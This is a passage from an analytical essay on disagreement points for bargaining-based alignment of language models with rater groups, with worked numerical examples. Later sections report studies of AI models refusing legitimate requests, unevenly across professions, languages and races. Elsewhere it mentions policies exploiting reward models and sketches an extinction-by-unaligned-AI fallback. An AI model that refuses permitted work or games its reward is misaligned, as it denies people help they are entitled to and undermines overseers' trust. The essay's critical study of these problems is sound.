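The lottery version is the same as the random-dictator point. Kaczmarek and colleagues use it with the ordinary Nash product, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use the weights as exponents in the product. This difference matters when the weights are unequal. If group 1 has three quarters of the weight, the lottery is worth (8, 2), which happens to match the current model's mixture D. The Nash solution is (8.6, 3.5) with equal exponents and (8.9, 2.75) with weighted exponents, because group 1's weight then counts in both the lottery and the product.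 A weighted product would still select Q from either worst point.

The own-share fallback has a better rationale than the other formulas. A party that gives up something it was entitled to has a claim to compensation, and the fallback doesn't rely on a terrible outcome that no one would choose. In AI, though, the entitlement itself has to be justified, because raters don't own a share of the model. Giving each group an equal share reflects a view about fairness rather than a fact about what would happen if bargaining failed.

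*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers states, companies or individuals that might build or buy an AI system together. If they can't agree on its policy, each may prefer to get a separate system. This fallback really could happen, and its value depends on whether each party cares about the other's system. Suppose the two groups each ran a model for half of all users. If each group cared about every user, the result would be (6, 4) again. If each cared only about its own users, both would have their favourite reply, worth (10, 8), and they would have nothing to bargain over. Group 2 worries about what other people do with information, so a separate model wouldn't satisfy it. Two smaller budgets might also produce two worse models, which would give both groups a reason to cooperate.

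The random-dictator point can be so good that it leaves little room for a bargain. Without Q, it lies on the frontier, so no policy improves on it for both groups. The same happens with a charitable budget whenever every worldview has a project that suits it well, because each then prefers its own share to any compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues intend this result, since they want to depart from proportional shares only where everyone gains. It may disappoint people who hoped bargaining would find a shared policy, because the model instead picks one group's preferred policy at random.

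### One bargain or many

All these formulas take a list of options as given. A developer also has to decide whether one bargain covers a single prompt or everything the model does, and this choice matters as much as the formula.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated decisions. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a fixed budget either to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally plausible. The first cares mostly about the budget, which it wants to go to extinction risk, and slightly prefers killing one person to letting two die. The second cares mostly about not killing, and slightly prefers giving the budget to homeless people.

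| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, each bargain has two options that the theories rank in opposite order, so the Nash solution is a fair coin toss, as shown above. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their average is (0, 0). If the theories bargain over both decisions together, the worst point is (−10, −10). The Nash solution from there is to let two die and fund work on extinction risk, which is worth (9, 9) and has by far the largest product of gains, 19 × 19 = 361. The random-dictator point for the joint bargain is (0, 0), and the Nash solution from there is also (9, 9).

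Separate bargains do so badly because scale invariance ignores how strong each theory's preferences are. The first theory has 19 points at stake in the budget and 1 in the killing, but taken separately, each decision looks like a simple conflict between the two theories' favourite options. A joint bargain keeps both decisions on one scale for each theory, so a small loss for a theory on one decision can be traded for a larger gain on the other.

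The same applies when one group cares a lot about one type of prompt and the other group cares a lot about another. Bargaining separately on each prompt would give each group its way half the time on both types, while bargaining over the whole policy would give each group what it wants on the type it cares about most. Zhong and colleagues' 2024 objective amounts to bargaining separately on each prompt, and their 2026 objective to bargaining over the whole policy.

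Joint bargaining needs more information, because a rater who compares two replies to one question doesn't reveal how much that question matters to them compared with others. The developer would have to ask raters to compare combinations of replies, for example a full answer about medicines and a referral about lock-picking, against a referral about medicines and a full answer about lock-picking.

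When the worst point is the disagreement point, adding prompts on which the groups agree can also change the Nash solution for the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose the model gets one request to convert units for every question about medicines, and both groups want the conversion to be correct. A correct conversion is worth 30 to group 1 and 5 to group 2, and a wrong one is worth 0 to both. The worst policy for either group gets all the conversions wrong, so the worst point for the pair of prompts is (0, 0). With correct conversions, the qualified answer now has gains of 38 and 10, with a product of 380. The referral has gains of 32 and 13, with a product of 416, so it becomes the Nash solution. Group 1 loses six points on medical questions because it gains a lot from correct conversions, which both groups want.

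Every policy with wrong conversions is dominated, so this is the dominated-option problem on a larger scale. The frontier's worst point and the random-dictator point avoid it because every policy on the frontier converts correctly, and so does every dictator. Correct conversions move these points to (32, 5) and (36, 9) respectively. The gains are the same as for the medical question alone, so the Nash solution is still Q. Since most of what a language model does is uncontroversial, this problem seems a stronger reason to reject the worst point over all options than the occasional harmful response on a list.

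Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard it as a serious defect that separate and joint bargains can give different results. A bargain over everything a person will ever decide is impractical, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that decisions can be grouped by what the agent is able to decide on now. Jenny can settle on any of the four combinations in advance, so she should treat them as options in a single choice, but she can't settle on a plan for the rest of her life. Applied to AI, their principle favours bargaining over the whole policy, because a developer who starts a training run is deciding how the model will respond to a very wide range of prompts. The principle doesn't help with the next model, which a separate decision will shape.

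### Whether to bargain at all

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, argues that developers should align AI systems with a bargain. He objects that two alternatives fail to select attractive compromises when these are available. One is a moral parliament, whose real or simulated members vote on what the AI should do. The other is maximising socially expected choiceworthiness, an average of how strongly the different moral views favour an action.

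The example of the four replies supports his claim about simple majority voting. If group 1 has 60% of the votes, it can pass the full answer every time, even though choosing Q instead would lose it only two points and gain group 2 five. Averaging is harder to fault here, since an equally weighted sum picks Q as long as the units are roughly comparable. But averaging fails when the only compromise is a mixture of two extremes. In a version of Jane's dilemma that Kaczmarek and colleagues calculate, she gives 60% probability to a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% to a theory on which the reverse holds. Averaging gives all the money to deworming, while the own-share bargain gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

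How well a bargain finds compromises depends on its disagreement point. When X is on the list and the disagreement point is the worst point, the Nash solution is mostly referrals, and Q appears only a third of the time. Lloyd's argument against voting and averaging therefore supports bargaining from particular disagreement points rather than bargaining in general.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively reached the opposite verdict in 2019, judging bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging. This averaging first puts each theory's utilities on a common range or spread, much as Peitler and Schlag do. They found little difference between the two methods in how they handle dominated options, and the four replies illustrate why. Including X widens the range of group 1's utilities from 10 to 20, and C then has the highest normalised sum, 1.6 against 1.525 for Q. Taking the range over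 the frontier alone keeps the choice at Q, just as taking the worst point over the frontier does for the Nash solution.

Two considerations decided the question for Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. The first was the discrepancy between separate and joint bargains. The second was how the Nash solution treats coin tosses. Someone torn between giving to poverty relief and to animal welfare often wants to split the money, and the Nash solution can support that. But it treats a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would agree.

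This second objection has less force for a language model. If a model answers the same type of question a million times and tosses a coin each time, about half the users get each reply, which is a split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a similar defence for individuals, that many people's coin tosses would add up to a split. However, they prefer to settle the problem of moral uncertainty in the abstract before asking which procedures have good results in practice. A deployed model does face the choice many times, but each user still gets only one reply, so the defence won't satisfy anyone who thinks that like cases deserve like answers.

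Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a way to avoid choosing at random, though they leave open whether to adopt it. The parties bargain as if the lottery were real, and if the result still leaves something to chance, the decision-maker takes the most probable option. If the parties disagree over full answers and referrals and no compromise is available, a group with 60% of the weight would get its favourite reply every time. The method therefore gives up the proportional shares that motivated the approach.

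In the 2024 journal version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt softened their verdict and called it an open question whether bargaining or normalised averaging is better. That seems right, because averaging, which they had preferred, shares bargaining's main defect. If Jenny normalises each theory's utilities separately for each decision, both theories have a range of 1 both times, and the sums tie. If she normalises over the four combinations together, the (9, 9) option wins easily. Kaczmarek and colleagues also note that normalised averaging has a problem of small worlds. Averaging avoids this problem only with a unit that stays fixed across decisions, and the lack of such a unit was a main reason to consider bargaining.

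## The model's present behaviour as the fallback

A developer who abandons a training run still has the model that the run started from. This fallback already exists, whereas the worst points and lotteries in the last section are hypothetical. Each party's disagreement utility is then its expected utility under the present model, also called the reference policy, and the bargain must leave no party worse off than that model does. In the example, the present model gives the full answer F three times out of four and the referral C otherwise, so the disagreement point D is (8, 2).

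Zhong and colleagues briefly mentioned this use of the reference policy in 2024, but it is otherwise an application of bargaining theory rather than an established way to train language models. Several published methods are similar, though, and their results show some of what can go wrong.

### Measuring each party's gain

For each prompt x, let y be a response from the new policy π and y′ a response from the reference policy. If each party m has its own reward model r_m, its gain is

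G_m(π) = average over prompts of [r_m(x, y) − r_m(x, y′)].

The Nash version of the objective maximises

log G₁(π) + log G₂(π), subject to G_m(π) > 0 for every party m.

Adding the logarithms of the gains ranks policies in the same order as multiplying the gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky version uses the same gains and also requires that nobody loses.

To estimate the gains, the developer draws a batch of prompts, samples a response from each model, scores both responses with every party's reward model and averages the differences for each party. Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, but this constant cancels in the difference because both responses answer the same prompt.

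The frontier points that leave neither group worse off than at D form a straight line from the qualified answer Q, at (8, 5), to (9.2, 2). Both rules select the midpoint, (8.6, 3.5), where each group gets half of its greatest possible gain. To reach this point, the new model gives the qualified answer 70% of the time and the full answer otherwise.

Sampling error is a minor problem. Group 1 gets either 10 or 2 from the present model, so an average over 48 responses has a standard error of 0.5, and 4,800 responses reduce it to 0.05. But more samples don't correct a mistake in the reward model. If group 1's reward model values the referral at 4 instead of 2, the estimate of group 1's disagreement utility rises from 8 to 8.5, and both solutions move to (8.85, 2.88). Group 2 then loses more than 0.6 points, even though the new model never gives the referral.

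The no-loss constraint does not determine who gets the benefit of training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a common form of constrained training, which maximises one primary objective and enforces the other preferences as constraints. With the present model's utilities as the floors, the result is (9.2, 2) if group 1's utility is the primary objective and (8, 5) if group 2's is. In each case, one group gets all the benefit while the other stays at its present utility. Dividing the benefit between them requires a further rule, such as one of the two bargaining solutions.

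Writing the constraint in terms of win rates avoids the need for utilities, but it ignores how much better or worse one response is than another. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises the probability that a new response beats one from a comparison policy on a primary objective, and constrains the other objectives. A developer could use the present model as the comparison policy and require every group to prefer the new response at least half the time. This would rule out the bargain at (8.6, 3.5), because group 1 prefers the new model's reply in only 36% of comparisons, counting ties as half, although the group's average utility rises. The present model usually gives F, which is slightly better for group 1 than Q, and occasionally gives C, which is much worse than Q.

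### What the KL penalty does instead

Standard training already penalises KL divergence from the reference policy, but for a different reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the penalty discourages drift because a policy that moves too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty does not depend on who gains or loses.

A small step can therefore hurt a group. If the developer fits one reward model to pooled labels from equal numbers of raters in the two groups, the Bradley–Terry fit scores the referral about 0.53 above the full answer. With the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's present probability by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 1, the share of referrals rises from 25% to 36%, which is worth (7.1, 2.9). Group 1 loses almost a point, although the KL divergence from the present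 model is only 0.03. At β = 5, the share of referrals is 82%, worth (3.4, 6.6). A stronger penalty, meaning a smaller β, would reduce group 1's loss, but no finite penalty would prevent it.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the general rule. After a small KL-penalised step of size η, an objective's expected reward changes by approximately

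η × covariance of that objective's reward with the score used in training,

where the covariance is over responses from the current policy. If high-scoring responses tend to be bad for a party, the step hurts that party. In the example the covariance for group 1 is −0.79, which is close to its actual loss of 0.89 at β = 1.

The no-loss constraint doesn't keep the new model close to the old one. If the present model gives Q once in a hundred replies, moving to 70% Q has a KL divergence of about 2.7, around ninety times that of the step that hurt group 1. A developer would probably want both the constraint and the penalty, because the reward models that measure the parties' gains can also be exploited. But a strong penalty may prevent the model from reaching the bargain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) raises a similar concern about fixed reference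 policies, although updating the reference at every iteration brought no substantial improvement in its experiments.

### Bargaining over each update

Training normally starts at the reference policy, where every party's gain is zero and the logarithm of that gain is undefined. The developer therefore needs a way to find a first step that helps every party. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) offers a method called Nash-MTL. It trains one network on several tasks and treats the tasks as parties that bargain over each change to the network's parameters. If the parties don't agree, the parameters stay as they are.

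Let gᵢ be the direction in parameter space that improves task i fastest, with a length equal to the rate of improvement. An update Δ, limited in size, is worth gᵢ · Δ to task i, and no update is worth 0 to every task. The Nash solution points in the direction

Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, with weights such that αᵢ × (gᵢ · Δ) = 1 for every task.

A task that gains little from the combined update gets a large weight. With two tasks, the method is equivalent to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. Adding a constant to a party's reward does not change its gradient gᵢ, so this bargain also doesn't require the rewards to have a meaningful zero point.

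Navon and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include exact gradients and sufficiently small steps, the loss on every task keeps falling. Training approaches a point from which no direction improves every task at once, and if the loss functions are convex, this point is on the Pareto frontier. On ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary joint training and 90% for a separate model for each task.

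Another Nash-MTL experiment shows how much the choice of fallback matters. When predicting eleven properties of molecules, Nash-MTL did 62% worse on average than separate models for each property, while simply adding the losses did 178% worse. An untrained network is an easy fallback to beat, but if the fallback had been a separate model for each task, the joint model would have left at least some tasks worse off than no agreement.

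Later work has kept the same fallback. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives tasks unequal weights and describes disagreement as keeping the current parameters and ending optimisation. The tasks would then also lose all their later improvements, but the zero in the formula covers only the present step. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses the framework to combine the specialised parts of a network.

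*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) has the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then uses their losses at that point as the disagreement levels for a bargain over the final parameters. This fallback is closer to what would happen without cooperation. However, applying the method to groups of raters would require the developer to decide how the groups compete, which could favour one of them.

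### Nash-MTL in language-model training

Lu and Jiang tested Nash-MTL on language models, along with eight other established methods and one of their own. In their main test, they rewarded small models for accuracy, clarity and brevity on competition mathematics problems. They count an objective as suffering interference if, while another objective improves, it falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range.

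When Nash-MTL was used with GRPO, accuracy suffered from interference on both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Nearly every other method also showed interference on these models, but only one of the ten methods did on the newer Qwen3-1.7B. Interference therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the method.

A fall from a peak doesn't necessarily break the no-loss rule, since the final model may still be better than the initial one. But when Lu and Jiang ran the methods with a different training algorithm, REINFORCE++, they did find losses against the starting point. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model started with an accuracy of 0.48 and finished between 0.38 and 0.46 under nine of the ten methods, including Nash-MTL. In an instruction-following test with the same model and algorithm, the helpfulness score fell from about 0.75 to 0.72 with equal weights and to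 0.63 with Nash-MTL, whose results also varied much more between runs.

So a method that aims to help every objective at each step can still leave one worse off at the end. Training estimates gradients from samples, and Navon and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the resulting errors. Checking for conflicting gradients would not have revealed the problem either, because Lu and Jiang found that the objectives' gradients rarely opposed each other. These experiments used automatic rewards (the helpfulness score was a word count) rather than feedback from groups of people, so they test the optimisation and not the fairness of the bargain. The results are a good reason to compare the finished model directly with the starting one.

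A strict rule at every step may also be undesirable. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) argues that rigid conflict avoidance can leave training stuck at a point where every preference could still improve. Its method accepts an update that lowers one preference's score if a dominant coalition of the others gains enough. Individual rationality allows such temporary losses because it concerns only the final outcome. But the same small group could be outvoted at every step, so it would need a guarantee that the developer will check its utility at the end and reject the model if that utility has fallen.

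### Baselines in two 2026 methods

*Maximin Relative Improvement* applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to prediction models and has the closest published equivalent of a reference policy. Its baseline is a predictor that ignores everything about the individual, such as one that predicts the average income of all workers for everyone. Since the developer could always fall back on that predictor, no group ends up worse off than under it. Minimising the largest shortfall doesn't guarantee this, and in the North Dakota example it left white workers below the baseline.

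This baseline is a deliberately uninformative default, so it doesn't carry over the choices behind a model already in use. It may still favour large groups. In classification, it predicts the overall rate for everybody, which is a poor guess for a small group with an unusual rate. That group starts with a lower disagreement utility, which never helps it under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A language model has no obvious equivalent of an average prediction, and the reference policy differs from one because earlier training has already shaped it.

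*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the sentences of a single response as the bargainers. The reward model gives the whole response one score, which the method divides among the sentences. It rewrites sentences one at a time and uses the changes in score to estimate each sentence's influence. It then maximises the sum of the logarithms of the sentences' utilities, which leads to the same equation as in Nash-MTL, with influences in place of gradients. Each sentence's share of the score is proportional to its utility. If two sentences have unrelated influences and one's influence is twice as strong as the other's, that sentence gets two thirds of the score.

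Here gains are measured from zero, which isn't the result of any failed agreement. Chen and colleagues say they chose Nash's formula for its mathematical properties, not its game-theoretic meaning. They report more stable and robust training, with preference alignment that remains competitive with that of other ways of assigning credit. These results support using the formula to divide a reward within a response, but they are not evidence about which fallback is fair to groups of people.

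### What the parties would be agreeing to

The best argument for using the present model as the fallback is that it could secure consent. If both groups already use it, neither has a selfish reason to block a change that benefits both. This choice also meets Vartiainen's complaint about unexplained disagreement points, because users would keep the present model if the developer cancelled the training run.

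This argument applies to the model that people are using, which may not be the reference policy. In the standard procedure, the reference policy is typically a model that has been trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons, and the developer may never have released it. Suppose a deployed model gives the groups (8, 2) and the reference policy for its replacement gives them (4, 6). A bargain can give both groups at least what the reference policy gives them and still leave group 1 several points worse off than it is now.

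Whether a group consents also depends on which prompts the average covers. The earlier pair of prompts combines a question about medicines with a unit conversion worth (30, 5) if correct. If the present model gets half of the conversions wrong, the disagreement point for the pair is (23, 4.5). If the new model gets every conversion right, both bargaining solutions give (6, 6) on the medical question and (36, 11) overall. Group 1 gains 13 points in total but gets two points less than before on the medical question, which is the topic the groups disagree about.

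Group 1 might accept this trade, or it might object that it should not have to give anything up for better arithmetic. The developer could require that no group lose on any type of prompt. Nash's rule would then choose Q for the medical question, but the requirement would also rule out trades between topics that might have helped both groups. The same issue arises within a group, because its average can rise while some of its members lose.

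### Entrenching earlier choices

The main objection is that the no-loss rule benefits a party in proportion to how well the present model already serves that party. The table shows the outcome for four possible present models, with the same two groups and the same replies. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are the same in each case.

| Present model | Disagreement point | Outcome of the bargain |
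|---|---|---|
| F 25%, C 75% | (4, 6) | (5, 6.5) |
| F 75%, C 25% | (8, 2) | (8.6, 3.5) |
| F 95%, C 5% | (9.6, 0.4) | (9.72, 0.7) |
| F always | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

In the last row nothing can change, because F is on the frontier and every alternative leaves group 1 with less than 10. Such a model could easily result from a skewed set of raters. If group 1 supplies 65% of the labels, an ordinary reward model scores F highest, and with a weak enough penalty the trained model gives F almost every time. If the developer then notices the imbalance, collects equal numbers of labels and bargains with the present model as the fallback, the new labels make almost no difference. Moving to Q would give group 2 five more points and group 1 two fewer, but the constraint rules it out.

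*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) provides evidence that training changes whose interests a model favours. Park studied OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment training. One experiment used 20 business scenarios with two options each and tested whether changes in context could reverse a model's recommendation. The other asked models to rank stakeholders and converted the rankings into weights. Alignment made Llama's recommendations much harder to reverse, and the commercial models' recommendations were about as hard to reverse or harder. Alignment also shifted the weights that models gave to stakeholders, and could reverse the stakeholders' original order.

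The comparison of the two Llama versions is the strongest part of the design because it isolates the effect of alignment training, which Park had to infer from behaviour for the commercial models. His stakeholders are also interests that a model ranks in business decisions, which are not quite the same as groups of users with their own preferences. Even so, the reversals are a problem for treating present behaviour as neutral. If alignment has reversed the ranking, bargaining from the aligned model would protect different parties than bargaining from the model before alignment.

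Park also calculates how hard a strong default is to undo. Bringing a model that recommends one option 90% of the time to even odds takes a KL divergence of at least 0.51. The minimum rises to 1.61 if the model recommends that option 99% of the time, and to 2.76 at 99.9%. He uses these numbers to describe what a customer can achieve by changing prompts, but the arithmetic also applies when a developer retrains the model with a KL penalty. Reversing a strong default then incurs a large penalty, and the no-loss constraint rules out the reversal altogether if the party that benefits from the default would lose.

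Group 1 doesn't own the model as a seller owns goods, and the model may favour the group only because of who happened to label the data. The group may still rely on the model, and people who have organised their work around a service have some claim not to lose it without warning. This claim supports gradual change or advance notice more than a permanent veto.

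## Refusal or non-deployment as the fallback

A fallback that doesn't depend on the present model wouldn't entrench earlier choices, and refusal is the obvious candidate. If two groups can't agree on how a model should answer a question, the model can always decline to answer it. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes refusal as a "null action" that never breaks the models' absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Refusal corresponds to "doing nothing", which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention as a disagreement point from outside the list of options.

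Like the imagined catastrophe, refusal keeps its value when the list of options changes. Adding the harmful response X or the reported referral E doesn't change the Nash solution, and it moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution by less than 0.03 points for either group.

### Why refusal favours one side

Group 1 values refusal at 0 and group 2 values it at 6, so the disagreement point is (0, 6). The frontier points that give group 2 at least 6 run from (6, 6) to the referral C, at (2, 8). The Nash solution is (3, 7.5), where the model refers the user elsewhere five times out of six and otherwise gives the qualified answer Q. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (3.6, 7.2), where each group gets 60% of its greatest possible gain. Both solutions are close to group 2's favorite outcome. With the present model as the fallback, both rules gave (8.6, 3.5), so group 1 loses at least five points when the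 fallback switches to refusal.

The model never refuses under either solution. Refusal matters only because group 2 could hold out for it at little cost. Every point on this part of the frontier satisfies

u₁ + 2u₂ = 18.

Refusal scores 0 + 2 × 6 = 12 on the same measure, which leaves 6 to divide. Nash's rule gives each group half, which is 3 points for group 1 and 1.5 points for group 2, whose points count double. Because group 1 starts from 0 and group 2 from 6, this even split of the gains leaves them with 3 and 7.5. As with the error message, the Nash solution would stay at Q if group 2 valued the fallback at 1 or less. For each point above 1, group 1 loses a full point and group 2 gains half a point, until the solution reaches C at a refusal value of 7.

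Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state that, in general, a party that stands to gain little from agreement has the stronger bargaining position. Here that party is group 2, because refusal is group 1's worst reply but is three quarters of the way from group 2's worst reply to its best. A model of bargaining in which the parties take turns making offers leads to a similar conclusion, because, as Garrido-Merchán explains, more patient parties have more bargaining power. If the AI refused every contested question until the groups agreed, group 2 would lose less by waiting.

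Refusal doesn't always help the cautious side, though. If a user has already taken too much of a medicine and asks what to do, group 2 would probably be the most eager for the model to answer.

The 6 also depends on what users do after a refusal. Suppose half of them find a full answer elsewhere and the other half give up. Ignoring the effort of searching, refusal is then worth (5, 3), and the Nash solution returns to Q. Anthropic similarly lists the free availability of information among the factors that affect how much weight a potential harm should get. A developer using refusal as the fallback would need to know where users go afterward, which comparisons between replies don't show.

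### Refusing a deal and refusing a user

No published method for training language models appears to use refusal or abstention as the disagreement point of a bargain. The numbers above come from applying the theory.

In bargaining theory, "refuse" means that a party rejects a deal, not that a model declines a user's request. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes the disagreement point as what enables each player to refuse cooperation unilaterally. A group's refusal of a deal leads the model to refuse a user only if somebody has decided that the model will stay silent whenever the groups disagree.

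Giving parties a veto can make the fallback a common result. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another made the only offer, and a single vote against it gave every group its fallback payoff. Two of the four available plans would have benefited every group, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B offered one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When the proposer could see how many groups each plan helped, it did so in 31 of 60. The voters approved all 37 of these offers. The representative of the losing group voted against each of the other 83, so those games ended in the fallback.

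Without the extra information, 54 of the 60 games ended in the fallback. Majority voting avoids this but removes the protection. In an earlier study by Ali with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, all at one group's expense. The players were models following a payoff table, and human raters might compromise more readily. Still, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules assume that the parties reach agreement. If the groups voted on a model's behaviour and refusal were the fallback, users could get many refusals.

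### Centring rewards on a stock refusal

The closest published relative is a method for combining several rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a response as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and r_ref is the reference response's score. They then train the model on

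u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

instead of on r.

The training score uses a logarithm because of the KL penalty. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β × training score). If the training score is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good, then at β = 1 the policy multiplies by that probability, so the responses most likely to be good gain the most. Subtracting r_ref also cancels the constant that comparisons don't determine. When Wang and colleagues kept the log-sigmoid but left out the subtraction, training went worse than with the raw reward.

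The method combines helpfulness and harmlessness by adding their transformed scores. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects, provided that the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response.

A sum of logarithms measured from a reference resembles the Nash objective, but it multiplies probabilities rather than gains. It also only lowers the score of a response that falls below the reference, whereas Nash's rule would exclude that response, so the method guarantees nothing to any party. Like any single score, it can't favour a mix of two responses over both of them.

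Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the zero only when they trained for harmlessness alone. The reference was then a set of variations on "I can't answer that", which they considered harmless enough. A canned reply wasn't suitable for helpfulness alone, so they used the 85th percentile of the rewards of the starting model's responses. When they combined the two rewards, the zero was closer to the starting model's behavior than to refusal. They used that model's median response as the reference for both rewards when picking the best of several samples, and in reinforcement learning they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

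On a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the combined method produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both rewards than a weighted sum of the raw rewards did. In the experiment on harmlessness alone, the model trained on the raw reward learned to send people to a doctor, therapist or lawyer, much like the referral C. It did this less when the stock refusal was the reference, because once a reply clearly beats a refusal, more caution adds almost nothing to its reward.

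That benefit may not carry over to groups that disagree about refusal. Suppose a developer used refusal as the reference for both groups in the example and treated their utilities as Bradley–Terry scores. The probability that both groups prefer a reply over refusal would be 78% for C, 27% for Q and 0.2% for the full answer F, so the referral would win again. The method isn't scale invariant either, since dividing group 2's scores by 20 would put Q first.

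### Who bears the cost of refusing

Refusal would be easier to defend as a neutral disagreement point if everyone lost about the same amount from it. Anthropic tells its models never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because people can lose useful information or access to important resources.

How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older test of needless refusals, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. The XSTest rates are low mostly because developers have caught up with that test.

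Refusals hinder some professions much more than these averages suggest. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, and three refused over half of the prompts that its designers had written as legitimate requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusal rate didn't rise with the level of risk. A biologist and a person who fears engineered diseases would value such refusals very differently, and the bargaining rules would favour the second person because of this difference.

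The burden of refusals can also vary with language and race. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity made up 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person". Google's Gemini refused nothing in either language, so safety did not require these refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) argues that needless requests for clarification should count too, since they stall the task as refusals do, and that marginalised users get more of this treatment.

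Automated audits can easily miss these harms. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tested several bias-detection tools on 154 confirmed refusals. One toxicity classifier flagged none of them. A dictionary of hurtful words flagged all of them, but only because it contains "can", which the software had split off from "can't". A language model used as a judge identified the refusal itself as a harm in about one in fifteen cases. An audit using the tools that can distinguish between responses would therefore rate the group that gets more refusals as suffering less bias.

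If a developer used such scores to estimate what refusal is worth to group 2, the error would change the bargaining outcome. Suppose the true value is 4 and the estimate is 6. The Nash solution should be (5, 6.5) but comes out as (3, 7.5), so group 1 loses two points. The people whose questions the model refuses may also not be among the raters, in which case the disagreement point would leave out their losses.

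### One prompt, a class of prompts or the whole system

When a model refuses a question, it in effect sets a policy for everyone who sends the same words. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent a message and then choosing the best response to all of them. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or want to stay safe, and a refusal would deny them an answer along with the few who mean harm.

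A developer can also refuse a whole class of prompts, often with a separate classifier that blocks them before the model answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, another test of needless refusals, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Training the model to follow a bargain would not change the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three quarters of the total.

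A broad refusal changes the bargain because it takes away replies that both groups want. The table shows this for a single bargain over all the prompts the fallback would affect. The middle column gives the value of the uncontroversial replies the groups would lose per contested question.

| What happens without agreement | Uncontroversial value lost | Nash solution for the contested question |
|---|---|---|
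| The model refuses the contested question | none | (3, 7.5) |
| The model refuses all questions about medicines | (4, 4) | (5, 6.5) |
| Nobody gets the system | (30, 30) | (8, 5) |
| Nobody gets the system | (30, 5) | (2, 8) |
| Nobody gets the system | (5, 60) | (10, 0) |

When group 2 also has something to lose, it can't hold out so easily, and the solution moves toward Q. But in the last two rows, the group that needs the system less gets its favourite answer to the medical question every time. Non-deployment is therefore no more neutral than refusal, because it favours whichever group could do without the model's other uses.

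The result of non-deployment is also harder to predict. If an older model stays in service, the fallback is again the present behaviour. If users move to a rival model that always gives the full answer, the disagreement point for the medical question is (10, 0), and no bargain can change the outcome.

### Bargaining twice, starting from extinction

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a bargain in which everyone dies if there is no agreement, so non-deployment is far worse than losing a product. She assumes that if people don't build an AI that is powerful enough to transform the world and aligned with human values, somebody will build an unaligned one that kills everyone. Her proposal is an informal sketch from 2021, and nobody has tested it on a language model.

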